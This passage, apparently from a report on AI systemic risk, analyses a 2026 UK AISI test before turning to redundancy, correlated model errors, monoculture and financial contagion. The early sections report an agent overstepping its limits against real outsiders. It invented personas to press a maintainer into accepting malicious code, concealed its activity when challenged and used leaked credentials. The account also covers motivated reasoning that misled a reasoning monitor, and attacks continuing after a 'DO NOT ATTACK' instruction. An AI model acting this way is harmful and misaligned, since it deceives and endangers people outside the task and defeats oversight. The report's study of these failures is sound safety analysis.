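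These records measure harm to the bank, including legal costs, but the definition excludes damage to its reputation. Harm to others appears only if the bank has to pay for it. A bank that used the hiring model and wrongly rejected 50 people would record no loss unless some of them sued. Near misses often cost the bank nothing, and the record of a loss filed under "fraud" or "system failure" may not show that an AI model was involved.

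### The July 2026 test

A test by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, shows how hard it is to separate a model's failure from an organisation's. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which AI agents tried to complete a cybersecurity exercise, typically by finding a protected piece of data on a simulated network. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

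In the most serious run, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project unrelated to the exercise. It invented several people and used them to press a maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged it, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. A member of the public who suspected the code opened it in an isolated environment, where it could do no damage. UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. The institute had deliberately given the agent internet access, so the agent did not break out of its test environment.

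#### What the model did

In its reasoning, Mythos 5 called the people it was targeting "personas", as if they were part of the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, tested whether this was an honest mistake. They restarted the run from a summary of the work up to just before the model submitted its code, and simulated everything after that. They added to the summary up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. With more of this information, Mythos 5 was more likely to say, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person. But when it continued the task, it attacked in every sample, even with all 16 additions. When the summary also contained a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", the model still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

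The model also gave poor reasons for treating the maintainer as simulated. It often cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent, although a human using such an assistant could have the same file. Järviniemi and colleagues found clearly invalid arguments only for the conclusion that allowed the attack to continue. They call this evidence of "motivated reasoning", but lack the information about the model's training needed to explain it.

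Anthropic's replays seem to conflict with the finding that Mythos 5 kept attacking however much evidence it had that the maintainer was real. According to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), the model began the attack in 83 per cent of replays from early in the run, but in only 13 per cent after Anthropic edited its earlier reasoning to mention possible harm to real people. In replays from the middle of the attack or later, it stopped on its own 2 per cent of the time, and 5 per cent of the time when the transcript showed that the developers were real. Timing may explain most of the difference, because the institute's replays began when the attack was already prepared. If so, a reminder that real people could be harmed works best before the model has committed to a plan. An explicit order can still work later, since the model held back in 22 of the 25 samples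 with the "DO NOT ATTACK" section.

The problem affects more than one model. In 100 other simulated scenarios, Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 per cent of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32 per cent. The other six models did so in 8 per cent or fewer. GPT-6 Astra's figure is hard to interpret because the model usually wrote that its tool results were fabricated. Newer Anthropic models rarely or never attacked, but they also suspected more often that they were being tested for alignment, so they may behave worse when they do not suspect a test.

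#### What the organisations chose

UK AISI had given all the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks to measure the most the models could do. The institute acknowledges that it had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. It did not tell the agents to leave outsiders alone, and nobody monitored the runs live. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also implied that no permitted solution existed. That mistake cannot fully explain the attacks, because agents sometimes attacked outsiders even with correct instructions.

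Anthropic suspects that flaws in its training environments also contributed to the incidents of that summer. To test this, it trained another model on 80 environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, that model attacked outside systems to complete its tasks. Before this training, the model did not misbehave to the same degree. Anthropic had also put less effort into monitoring evaluations, especially those run by outside partners, than into monitoring its own coding agents.

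| Layer of defence | Responsible | Condition during the test |
|---|---|---|
| The model's training | Anthropic | Failed in nine of 43 runs |
| Filters against cyberattacks | The institute, with the developers' permission | Off |
| Instructions | The institute | No ban on targeting outsiders; wrong in some runs |
| Network restrictions | The institute | Internet open |
| Monitoring | The institute | General security checks only |
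| Review of new code | The software project | Worked |

Reason's model fits this table well. Most of the layers were missing or weak before the test began, and the one that finally held consisted of people who did not know they were part of it. Perrow's theory accounts for the unusual combination of an open network, a faulty instruction and a persistent agent. It also accounts for the lack of damage, since code review is loosely coupled and a person must approve each change. High-reliability researchers could point out that staff stopped every run within an hour of the alarm on 28 July, but that the behaviour had started on 25 July. The incident fits all of these theories, so it does not help to choose between them.

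The layers can also fail together. Between January and July 2026, Claude models attacked real systems during four other cybersecurity evaluations in which a partner had mistakenly left internet access open. Anthropic found that one type of monitor, which reads a model's reasoning, would have missed the worst case because the reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. Anthropic had initially described three of these incidents as closer to operational failures, based largely on the models' stated beliefs, but later concluded that the models' reasoning was biased and their behaviour reckless.

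The model and the organisations can share the blame. Every run had internet access, and agents misused it in only 10 of 122, so access alone did not cause the attacks. But without it, the model could not have reached anyone outside. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) accepts that a test environment must prevent harm however a model behaves. According to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute paused its riskiest cyber evaluations, tightened internet access, introduced live monitoring and changed how it designs tests. It had resumed most of its evaluations by October. Anthropic now asks outside testers to confirm that each exercise has a permitted solution and to state the exercise's limits as instructions.

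#### Who was exposed

The individuals most exposed were the maintainer, whom the invented people tried to deceive, and others who received messages or files from the agent. None of them had agreed to take part in a test. The organisations at risk included the software project and its host, GitHub, as well as the institute and Anthropic, whose reputations and work suffered. An operational-loss record at the institute might include the cost of the pause, but not the hours that people outside the institute spent dealing with its agent.

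Society was not exposed, but the code could have reached anyone who installed the software if the maintainer had approved it. In one of the four other incidents, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software comes, and 15 systems installed it. Anthropic reports that the model then used login details leaked by one of those systems to enter a security company's database.

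## Shared models, simultaneous failure and redundancy

Most of the defences around UK AISI's test were weak or missing at the same time. Engineers who design aircraft and nuclear power stations guard against failures with *redundancy*, a second means of doing a job if the first fails. This helps only if whatever stops the first system leaves the second working. Engineers call it a *common-cause failure* when one cause disables several components together. AI raises the same problem on a larger scale, because thousands of organisations may depend on one model, and many of them use a second model to check the first.

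### Backups in aircraft and nuclear power stations

In a modern Airbus, the pilot's stick sends signals to computers, which move the control surfaces on the wings and tail. Three of the company's engineers, Traverse, Lacaze and Souyris, in *Airbus Fly-by-Wire*, explain how these computers back one another up. Aviation rules require that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, and they limit the probability of a catastrophic combination of failures to about one in a billion per flight hour. (The Boeing 737 MAX, in which one faulty sensor could make the software push the nose down, lacked this protection.)

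Each Airbus computer has two halves that run different software. One half sends commands and the other checks them. If their results differ too much, the computer disconnects itself and another takes over. On the A340-600, any one of four computers can control the plane's pitch (nose up or down) on its own. Three would meet the safety requirements, but Airbus added a fourth so that the plane can take off with one broken.

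Identical computers can share a design fault, so Airbus uses two types with different processors, software and specifications. One type is deliberately simpler, which makes it more robust. On one A320 flight the air conditioning failed, and the heat made both of the more complex computers fail. Traverse and colleagues cite this case as evidence that the simpler type was worth having. They also report that, as the number of electronics suppliers shrinks, design teams that choose parts separately are increasingly likely to choose some of the same ones, so the teams now agree in advance to use different parts.

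Three computers sharing one power supply would also all stop if it failed. Yeh (1998) explains in *Design considerations in Boeing 777 fly-by-wire computers* that Boeing tripled the 777's electrical power, hydraulic power and communication paths as well as its computers. *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988), guidance from the US aviation regulator, the FAA, lists redundancy and isolation (keeping systems apart) among its principles of safe design, and warns that one principle alone is seldom adequate.

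Nuclear engineers call each complete set of safety equipment a *train*. A train has its own pumps, cables and power supply, and should be physically separate from the others. At the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama in 1975, a worker looking for air leaks with a candle set fire to the foam around some cables. Cables for backup cooling systems ran through the same space and were among the roughly 1,600 that the fire damaged. Newer designs, such as the European Pressurised Reactor, put four trains in four separate buildings.

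Trains are parallel copies that do the same job. *Defence in depth* adds successive layers that do different jobs, so that each can limit the damage if the previous one fails. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group described five levels in 1996:

1. Prevent faults through cautious design, good construction and careful operation.
2. Detect faults and return the plant to normal before they cause an accident.
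3. Control the accidents that the designers planned for, using safety systems such as emergency cooling.
4. Limit a more severe accident, above all by keeping radioactive material inside the containment building.
5. Protect people outside the plant if radioactive material escapes, for example by evacuating them.

A large enough event can damage several levels of defence at once. In March 2011 a tsunami flooded generators, switchgear and batteries at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, leaving only one emergency diesel generator supplying power. The flood disabled emergency cooling at the third level and left staff without the instruments and power they needed for the fourth. Earthquake and tsunami damage across the region also made the evacuation harder.

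### The mathematics of common-cause failure

Suppose a plant has two backup pumps, and each fails to start once in every 1,000 times the plant needs it. If the failures are independent, the chance that both pumps fail together is 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million.

The *beta-factor model*, which the engineer Karl Fleming introduced in the 1970s, drops the assumption that all failures are independent. It divides each pump's failures into two parts. A share β (beta) comes from causes that disable both pumps, such as a flood or a batch of bad fuel, and the remaining failures are independent. If Q is the probability that one pump fails, the probability that both fail is

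βQ + ((1 − β)Q)²

With Q = 0.001 and β = 10 per cent, the calculation is:

- Both fail from a shared cause: 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0001
- Both fail separately: (0.9 × 0.001)² = 0.00000081
- Total: 0.00010081, or about one in 10,000

The pair fails about 100 times as often as it would if all failures were independent, and nearly all of these double failures have a shared cause. A third pump of the same kind would barely help, because the shared cause would disable it too. Separating the pumps well enough to cut β to 1 per cent would help far more, reducing double failures to about one in 91,000. Making each pump ten times more reliable, with β still at 10 per cent, would reduce them to about one in 100,000. The same choice between making systems more independent and making each one more reliable arises with AI.

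The problem is worse for software, because two copies of one program give the same wrong answer to the same input. For software faults, β is therefore 100 per cent. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether having different programmers write each version would solve this. Students at two universities independently wrote 27 versions of one program, and the researchers ran each version on a million test cases. More than one version failed in 1,255 cases, far more than independent mistakes would have produced. Some programmers had made the same errors on difficult parts of the problem.

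### Double-checking in medicine

Many hospitals require a second nurse, as a backup, to check high-risk drugs before the first nurse gives them. In an independent check, the second nurse works out the dose without knowing the first nurse's answer. Asking a colleague to confirm that a syringe holds five milligrams is not an independent check, because the question suggests the answer.

The evidence that double-checking works is weaker than its wide use suggests. Koyama and colleagues (2020) reviewed 13 studies and found too little good evidence to conclude that it reduces medication errors. Westbrook and colleagues (2021) watched nurses give more than 5,000 doses to children in an Australian hospital. When double-checking was mandatory, only about 1 per cent of the checks were independent, and double-checking was not clearly linked to fewer errors. Errors were less common when nurses chose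 to double-check without being required to, possibly because they took those checks more seriously.

A second person can still catch many errors. In a simulation by Douglass and colleagues (2018), every pair of nurses who double-checked noticed that a vial held the wrong drug, compared with 54 per cent of nurses who checked alone. But only a third of the pairs noticed a wrong dose, compared with 9 per cent of single nurses. Two people may miss the same mistake because it is hard to see, even if neither influences the other.

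An AI reviewer can be misled by the reasoning of the model it checks, much as a nurse can be influenced by hearing an answer before checking it. This happened to an Anthropic monitor that saw an agent's reasoning. A reviewer that sees only the result avoids this problem, but it may still find the same things difficult as the model it checks.

### Why a better shared algorithm can give worse results

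*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) uses the term *algorithmic monoculture* to mean that many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The term borrows from farming, where one disease can destroy a region's crop if every field has the same variety. Kleinberg and Raghavan show that algorithmic monoculture can do harm even without a shock like this.

In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same group of candidates. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or with an algorithm available to both. The algorithm is more accurate than either evaluator, but it gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate on its list still available.

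Take three candidates who are worth 100, 50 and 0 to either firm. Suppose a human evaluator ranks the best one first 57 per cent of the time, and the algorithm does so 60 per cent of the time. Under the Mallows model, a standard way to describe imperfect rankings that Kleinberg and Raghavan also use, a firm's average hire is worth:

| | Rival uses its own evaluator | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
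| Firm uses its own evaluator | 62.1 | 61.4 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 63.8 | 61.8 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does, so both adopt it. Each then gets 61.8, less than the 62.1 it would have got if neither had adopted it. Because both use the same ranking, they make the same mistakes. If the algorithm ranks the best candidate last, neither firm hires that person, whereas a second evaluator might have noticed the mistake.

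Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that this can happen under two conditions. First, when two equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, each ranking's first choice must be better, on average, than its second choice. Second, the firm that hires second must do better if the first firm used a less accurate ranking, because that leaves stronger candidates.

The proof uses the level of accuracy at which a firm starts to copy its rival by adopting the same algorithm. If the algorithm is only as accurate as an evaluator, the firm that hires second prefers a ranking of its own. If the algorithm is almost perfect, every firm wants it. At some accuracy in between, a firm whose rival uses the algorithm does equally well whether or not it switches. That firm is worse off than if neither used the algorithm, because its rival now leaves weaker candidates behind. With a slightly better algorithm,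 both firms prefer to adopt it, even though both are still worse off than if neither did.

In the numerical example, the loss is only about half a per cent. The theorem proves that a better algorithm can make things worse, but it does not show that this usually happens or that the loss is large.

### Measuring how often systems fail the same person

Kleinberg and Raghavan are concerned with the quality of the people whom firms hire. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, look instead at the people whom the systems fail. They define *outcome homogenisation* as

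observed rate at which every system fails the same person ÷ rate expected if the failures were independent

The expected rate is the product of the systems' separate failure rates. Suppose three lenders wrongly refuse 10, 20 and 25 per cent of creditworthy applicants. If their mistakes were unrelated, all three would refuse 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.5 per cent, or 50 people in 10,000. If all three refuse 200 of the 10,000, homogenisation is 200 ÷ 50 = 4. A value of 1 means no more overlap than chance would produce. The two pumps with a 10 per cent share of common causes would have a value of about 100.

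Interpreting the result also requires the failure rates. Two identical systems that each fail 10 per cent of people score 10 (0.1 ÷ 0.1²), while two that each fail 1 per cent score 100, although the overlap is complete in both cases.

Bommasani and colleagues tested whether systems with shared components fail the same people more often. Using US census data, they trained separate models to predict whether someone had a job, how their income compared with the poverty line, and whether they had health insurance. They compared models trained on the same people's records with models that each had their own sample. Sharing data generally increased the overlap in failures, or homogenisation, in both the census data and a set of German credit records. It hardly changed the error rates, so a test of accuracy alone would have missed the effect. The overlap was also greater when measured for individuals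 than for racial groups, so an audit by race could miss people whom every system fails.

Sharing a foundation model gave mixed results. Image classifiers built on one such model, CLIP, failed on the same faces less often than classifiers trained from scratch, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. They suggest that CLIP's much broader training may have kept the classifiers from learning the quirks of a small dataset. So two products built on the same model will not necessarily fail together.

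### Do different language models make the same mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is one of the largest tests of whether models from different companies really differ. The researchers compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions from one public leaderboard, and of 349 models to 12,032 questions from another. For each pair of models, they took the questions that both got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer. This avoids treating two good models as alike just because both are usually right.

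On the smaller leaderboard, when both models in a pair were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent expected by chance. On the larger one, which offered more answers per question, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Models from the same company or with the same basic architecture agreed more often, as did more accurate models, even from different companies. One model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly known connection, gave the same wrong answer in more than 99 per cent of the cases where both were wrong.

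Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well 60 CVs fitted 30 job descriptions, and simulated a market in which each employer interviews the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers chose at random, 0.3 per cent of applicants would get no interview (0.75²⁰). When the employers used different language models, about 20 per cent got no interview. Some of these applicants may have been unsuitable for the job, so error may not explain the whole difference.

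Studies from 2026 mostly support the finding, using different tasks and often newer models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5 per cent. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but there was no way to tell from the vote which model to trust.

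Researchers can also express the overlap as a number of independent answers. If N answers have an average error correlation of ρ (rho, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical), averaging them is equivalent to averaging about N ÷ (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent answers. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked small models for rough numerical estimates and found a correlation of 0.906 between answers from the same model. Thirty such answers are therefore equivalent to 30 ÷ (1 + 29 × 0.906) = 1.1 independent ones. Between different models the correlation was 0.591, so even an unlimited number of models would be equivalent to only about 1.7 independent answers. *Hidden Clones* (2026) uses another method to study models that answer questions about images, and estimates that 17 of them are equivalent to fewer than three independent voters.

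A comparison of pairs can still miss the worst case, in which every model fails. Suppose three models answer four questions, and each gets two wrong:

| Wrong answers | Model A | Model B | Model C | All three wrong on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 1 and 2 | 1 and 3 | 1 and 4 | Question 1 |
| Case 2 | 1 and 2 | 1 and 3 | 2 and 3 | None |

In both cases, every pair of models shares exactly one wrong answer, so the pairs look equally independent. But in case 1 no model answers question 1 correctly, while in case 2 at least one model is right on every question. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) therefore measures the rate of joint failure directly. All 67 models tested, from 21 providers, failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2 per cent), about 2.5 times the rate predicted from their pairwise correlations. Because there were so few joint failures, the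 true rate could be anywhere from 3 to 8 per cent.

A low correlation between two models on one set of tasks may not carry over to another. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) measured how far models' responses deviated on 62 tasks. Most of the models deviated on the same tasks, with an average correlation of 0.90, but the correlation between Claude and Gemini was only 0.12. But in *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. A buyer who chose Claude and Gemini as a diverse pair because of the first result could still get highly correlated errors in forecasting.

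### Shared faults or hard questions?

Unrelated models may fail together simply because some questions are hard. Suppose half the questions in a test are easy and half are hard, and two unrelated models each get 5 per cent of the easy ones and 55 per cent of the hard ones wrong. Each model fails on 30 per cent of the test. Multiplying these overall rates gives a joint failure rate of 9 per cent (0.3 × 0.3), but both models would actually fail on about 15 per cent of the questions, the average of 0.05² and 0.55².

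Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed the two leaderboards that Kim and colleagues had used. Once they allowed for the difficulty of each question, much of the excess correlation disappeared, and for some pairs it became slightly negative. However, researchers have to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers, so if nearly all the models share a fault, the questions it affects will look hard and the adjustment will hide the fault. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, the models' errors seemed unrelated, and the correlation appeared only when they added models from other companies. On the larger leaderboard, models formed clusters that matched their origins better than their skills, so some monoculture remained. On the smaller one, the data were inconclusive.

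The reason models fail together affects the remedy, even though it makes no difference to someone whom every system has failed. If the models share a fault from their training data, a model trained on different data may avoid it. If a case is hard for any model, a second supplier will not help, and the case may require a person or another kind of evidence. Engineers count both shared faults and shared difficulties as common causes, since a flood can disable two well-designed pumps just as a manufacturing defect can.

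### Is one good model better than many?

In *Correlated Errors*, employers in the simulated market hired the best people when they used the latest model from each AI company. Those models made more similar errors than a random selection of models, but their greater accuracy outweighed the loss of diversity.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show why with a formula. If two models have error rates p₁ and p₂, the probability that both are wrong is

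p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

For the two pumps, with error rates of 0.001 and a correlation of 0.1, this gives a joint failure rate of about one in 10,000, the same as the beta-factor model. Language models fail far more often than pumps. Suppose two models each accept a quarter of false claims, and their errors have a correlation of 0.36. Then 13 per cent of false claims get past both models. Replacing one with an equally accurate model from another family might lower the correlation to 0.26 and the joint rate to 11.1 per cent. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but using two models that each accept only a fifth of false claims would lower the joint rate to 9.8 per cent.

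Gorbett and colleagues found much the same when they tested 15 models from five families. With one method of reading the models' internal activity, errors were less correlated in pairs from different families than in pairs from the same family (0.26 against 0.36), but the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower (8.9 against 9.8 per cent). With another method, that share was slightly higher for pairs from different families (8.9 against 8.4 per cent).

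In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) reject the claim that monoculture shuts more people out of work. (Raghavan also co-wrote the 2021 theory.) If 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten will go without one however the firms rank them. In the simulation that left a fifth of applicants without an interview, employers did not have to fill a fixed number of places. Hedden and Raghavan are right about the total, but the same ten people could miss out every year if the algorithm never changed. They reply that firms often experiment with their algorithms. Their argument about the total also does not apply to medicine, where no fixed number of patients must be misdiagnosed, and a second opinion from the same model would be worth very little.

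Hedden and Raghavan also argue that one algorithm can combine the knowledge of many. In their simulations with 1,000 candidates, firms that shared the average of everyone's estimates made slightly better hires than firms with separate estimates, and clearly better ones than firms that shared a single estimate. They admit that collecting all that information may cost too much in practice. The combined algorithm would also remain a single point of failure if it broke down or someone tampered with it.

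Competition may also limit the damage, since a firm can profit by finding good candidates whom its rivals' algorithm overlooks. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates how much a hiring market can lose when firms choose their rankings selfishly, and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in that setting. Welfare here means the total value of the people hired, which can be high even when some individuals do very badly.

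Perhaps the most convincing objection to monoculture, for Hedden and Raghavan, is that a shared system may stop learning. If the first few recruiters scroll past someone's profile, a hiring platform may rank that person lower, and then nobody finds out whether the low ranking was a mistake. Recruiters who search in different ways are more likely to find people the platform has overlooked.

A single system is easier to inspect and repair than many separate ones. Hedden and Raghavan note that discrimination is easier to trace when one ranking determines the results than when many do. OpenAI, for example, could withdraw its faulty GPT-4o update for all users at once. But withdrawing a faulty update does not always reverse its effects. In July 2024, an update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The company withdrew it within about 80 minutes, but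 technicians had to repair many of the machines by hand.

### When diversity is worth its cost

Using different models is most valuable when simultaneous failures do more damage than the same number of separate ones. Suppose 1,000 hospitals use one AI model that fails on one day in 1,000. They lose an average of 365 hospital-days a year. If they instead used ten less reliable models, each serving 100 hospitals and failing on one day in 200, they would lose 1,825. The single model loses fewer days, but it fails in every hospital at once. If neighbouring hospitals can take over the work of 100 others but nobody can take over the work of all 1,000, the ten models may still be safer. The single model is better for a tool that suggests wording for routine letters, because 1,000 failures on one day are no worse than 1,000 spread over a year.

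A second model also has to be good enough and different enough to help. Chen found that on tasks with checkable answers, combining models rarely beat using the best single one, and that gains came from combining models that fail on different questions, not from adding more models. Having different suppliers is poor evidence that two models differ, since the Google and Writer models made nearly identical errors. A buyer would need to test both models on the same cases from its own work and count how often both fail on the same case.

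Such tests normally require someone to know the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues partly avoid this by giving two models a claim and its opposite separately, for example that 61 is larger than 72 and that 61 is smaller than 72. If both models label both claims as true, they must have made a shared mistake, even if the tester does not know which claim is true. The method gives only a minimum for shared mistakes, because it cannot distinguish two models that both label the false claim as true and the true claim as false from two models that are right.

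The most independent backup for an AI model may be a simpler system that doesn't use AI. Airbus made its second type of computer simpler, and a hospital can likewise set a fixed maximum dose in an infusion pump. Because the limit doesn't rely on a language model, it will stop a tenfold overdose whichever model recommended it. It will not catch a wrong dose within the normal range, so it cannot replace a second opinion.

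Organisations must also decide what happens when two systems disagree. Suppose two models monitor a plant, and each gives a false alarm once in 1,000 checks. If either can order an emergency shutdown alone, false shutdowns happen up to twice as often as with one model. If both must agree, false shutdowns become rarer, but one model's mistake is enough to block a shutdown that the plant needs. An Airbus computer can disconnect itself because another is ready to take over. When two AI models disagree about a patient or a loan, the backup is usually a person with the time and authority to decide, which adds to the cost of the second model.

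## How failures spread from one organisation to another

An organisation with good backups can still be harmed by a failure elsewhere. A hospital that uses no AI may run short of dressings because its supplier's ordering model broke down. This is a cascade, in which one organisation's failure causes others to fail in turn. It differs from several organisations failing because they all use the same faulty model. Economists have long measured cascades among banks, and financial authorities now draw on that work to study AI.

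### The steps of a cascade

Suppose a bank's AI fraud detector wrongly freezes the account of a food wholesaler. This failure can only spread to other organisations through a link between them, such as the wholesaler's weekly payment to a haulage firm. The effect on the haulage firm depends on its cash reserves. If it has a month's cash, it can keep driving until the bank corrects the mistake, but if it has only two days' cash, it will be unable to buy fuel and its lorries will stop.

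Feedback can then enlarge the damage. Shops with empty shelves stop paying the wholesaler, so it still cannot pay the haulage firm after the bank unfreezes the account. Arnscheidt and colleagues call feedback destabilising when a change causes more of the same change, and stabilising when it dampens the change. If a rival wholesaler quickly supplied the shops, that would be stabilising.

Failures can also feed back between different kinds of network. In *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) point out that a power cut can take down internet connections, which can cause further power cuts. They give the example of an AI system that controls the water used to cool data centres, including those that run AI. A fault could spread from the AI system to the water supply and back again. They expect less danger from AI systems with few connections to anything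 else.

Mythos 5's attack through the PyPI repository, which ended in a security company's database, went through the first three steps but involved no feedback, which would have made it much worse. In September 2025, for example, self-copying malware known as Shai-Hulud stole developers' login details and used them to infect other packages they maintained, spreading to more than 500 packages.

### Three banks

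Among banks, the links and the reserves are both sums of money, so the first three steps come down to arithmetic. A bank that has lent to a failed bank loses

amount owed × (1 − share recovered)

and it fails too if this loss is greater than its capital.

Suppose bank A fails while owing 100 to bank B, and B owes 80 to bank C. Creditors recover 40 per cent of what a failed bank owes them, so B loses 100 × 0.6 = 60. If B fails, C loses 80 × 0.6 = 48.

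| B's capital | C's capital | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 50 | B survives with 10 left, and C loses nothing |
| 50 | 50 | B fails, and C survives with 2 left |
| 50 | 40 | B and C both fail |

The same default by A topples no other bank, one or two, depending only on how much capital the others hold.

Feedback can change these results. In the first row, suppose B also holds 400 of bonds and C holds 100 of the same bonds. B's loss alarms its lenders, who ask for their money back, so B sells bonds in a hurry and their price falls by 5 per cent. B loses another 20 but had only 10 of capital left, so it fails. C then loses 48 on its loan to B and 5 on its own bonds. The total of 53 exceeds its capital of 50, so C fails as well.

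Glasserman and Young (2015) modelled networks of banks and showed that unpaid debts are unlikely to bring down many banks unless something else, such as falling asset prices or the cost of bankruptcy, adds to the losses. Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi (2015) found that dense connections make a banking system safer when shocks are small and more fragile when they are large. Suppose bank A defaults and repays only 40% of what it owes to four other banks, each with capital of 50. If A owes each bank 25, each loses 15 and survives. If A owes each bank 100, each loses 60 and fails.

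### CoVaR and SRISK

A network model requires data on who owes what to whom, which banks usually keep confidential. Two widely used measures rely on share prices and published accounts instead.

CoVaR, which Tobias Adrian and Markus Brunnermeier developed, measures how much the whole system stands to lose when one firm is in distress. It builds on *value at risk*, the loss that a firm or market exceeds only rarely, for example in 5 per cent of weeks. CoVaR is the system's value at risk in the weeks when firm *i* is doing very badly:

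P(system's loss > CoVaR, given that firm *i* is in distress) = 5%

Economists then compare this with the system's value at risk when the firm is in its normal state:

ΔCoVaR = CoVaR with firm *i* in distress − CoVaR with firm *i* in its normal state

Suppose that in weeks when bank X is in its normal state, the banking system loses more than 2 per cent of its value one week in 20. In weeks when X is in distress, the system loses more than 6 per cent one week in 20. X's ΔCoVaR is the difference, 4 percentage points. Adrian and Brunnermeier caution that this does not show that X causes the extra losses. A fall in house prices, for example, could hurt X and every other bank at once.

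SRISK, which Brownlees and Engle (2017) set out, estimates how much capital a firm would lack in a general crisis, such as a 40 per cent fall in the stock market over six months. The formula is

SRISK = kD − (1 − k)(1 − L)E

where D is the firm's debt, E is the market value of its shares, L is the fraction of that value it would lose in the crisis, and k is the capital it should hold as a share of its assets, often 8 per cent.

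Suppose a bank has debts of 920 and shares worth 80, which would lose half their value in a crisis. The bank would be left with 40 of capital but would need 76.8, so its SRISK is 0.08 × 920 − 0.92 × 0.5 × 80 = 36.8. A second bank has the same total assets but debts of 840 and shares worth 160. Its SRISK is 0.08 × 840 − 0.92 × 0.5 × 160 = −6.4, so it would have capital to spare. Adding up the positive figures for all banks gives a rough estimate of what rescuing the whole system might cost.

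SRISK identifies firms with too little in reserve, and ΔCoVaR identifies firms whose distress coincides with trouble elsewhere. Neither measure traces how a failure spreads, so they cannot distinguish a cascade from a shock that hits every firm. Network models can make this distinction if the necessary data exist.

### AI and the known sources of financial instability

No financial authority has yet published a CoVaR for AI models. Instead, economists have mostly compared the features of AI with conditions that are known to make financial systems fragile. Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues do this in a note based on their December 2025 report for the scientific advisers of the European Systemic Risk Board. They start from five sources of systemic risk:

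- *Liquidity mismatch*: an institution owes money that people can withdraw at any time, but holds assets it cannot sell quickly.
- *Common exposures*: many institutions would lose money from the same event.
- *Interconnectedness*: institutions have complex financial ties to one another.
- *Lack of substitutes*: few suppliers can provide a critical service.
- *Leverage*: institutions have borrowed heavily compared with their own funds.

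Leverage can turn a fall in asset prices into a larger one. A fund with 10 of its own money and 90 of borrowed money holds assets of 100. If those assets lose 5 per cent of their value, the fund has assets of 95 and only 5 of its own money. To get back to holding ten times its own money, it must sell 45 of its assets, leaving 50. Those sales push prices down further for everyone who owns the same assets.

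Cecchetti and colleagues match these sources with features of AI, of which five stand out:

| Feature of AI | How it could make finance less stable | Main sources of risk affected |
|---|---|---|
| Concentration | A few suppliers serve many firms, and switching is expensive | Interconnectedness, lack of substitutes |
| Uniform models | Firms take similar positions and react to news in the same way | Common exposures, leverage |
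| Speed | Losses spread before people can stop them | Common exposures, interconnectedness |
| Overreliance | Users follow a model without checking it, then abandon it as soon as it errs | Common exposures, liquidity mismatch |
| Difficulty of monitoring | Supervisors overlook indirect links until there is a crisis | All five |

Overreliance on AI could cause a kind of bank run. Suppose 50 investment funds use the same AI tool to judge which bonds are as safe as cash, and nobody checks its answers. Then someone finds that the tool has misread the terms of one type of bond. The funds no longer know which of their bonds are safe, so they all try to sell, while their own investors ask for their money back. The funds may suffer heavy losses even if the error affected very few bonds.

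Speed has already caused trouble in markets run largely by ordinary software. On 6 May 2010, an automated program sold a very large number of US share futures. Other automated traders bought many of them and quickly resold them to one another. US regulators later found that high-frequency traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. The exchange's systems then halted trading for five seconds, after which the price began to recover. Cecchetti and colleagues suggest that such "circuit breakers" may need to cover more products and act more often as AI use grows.

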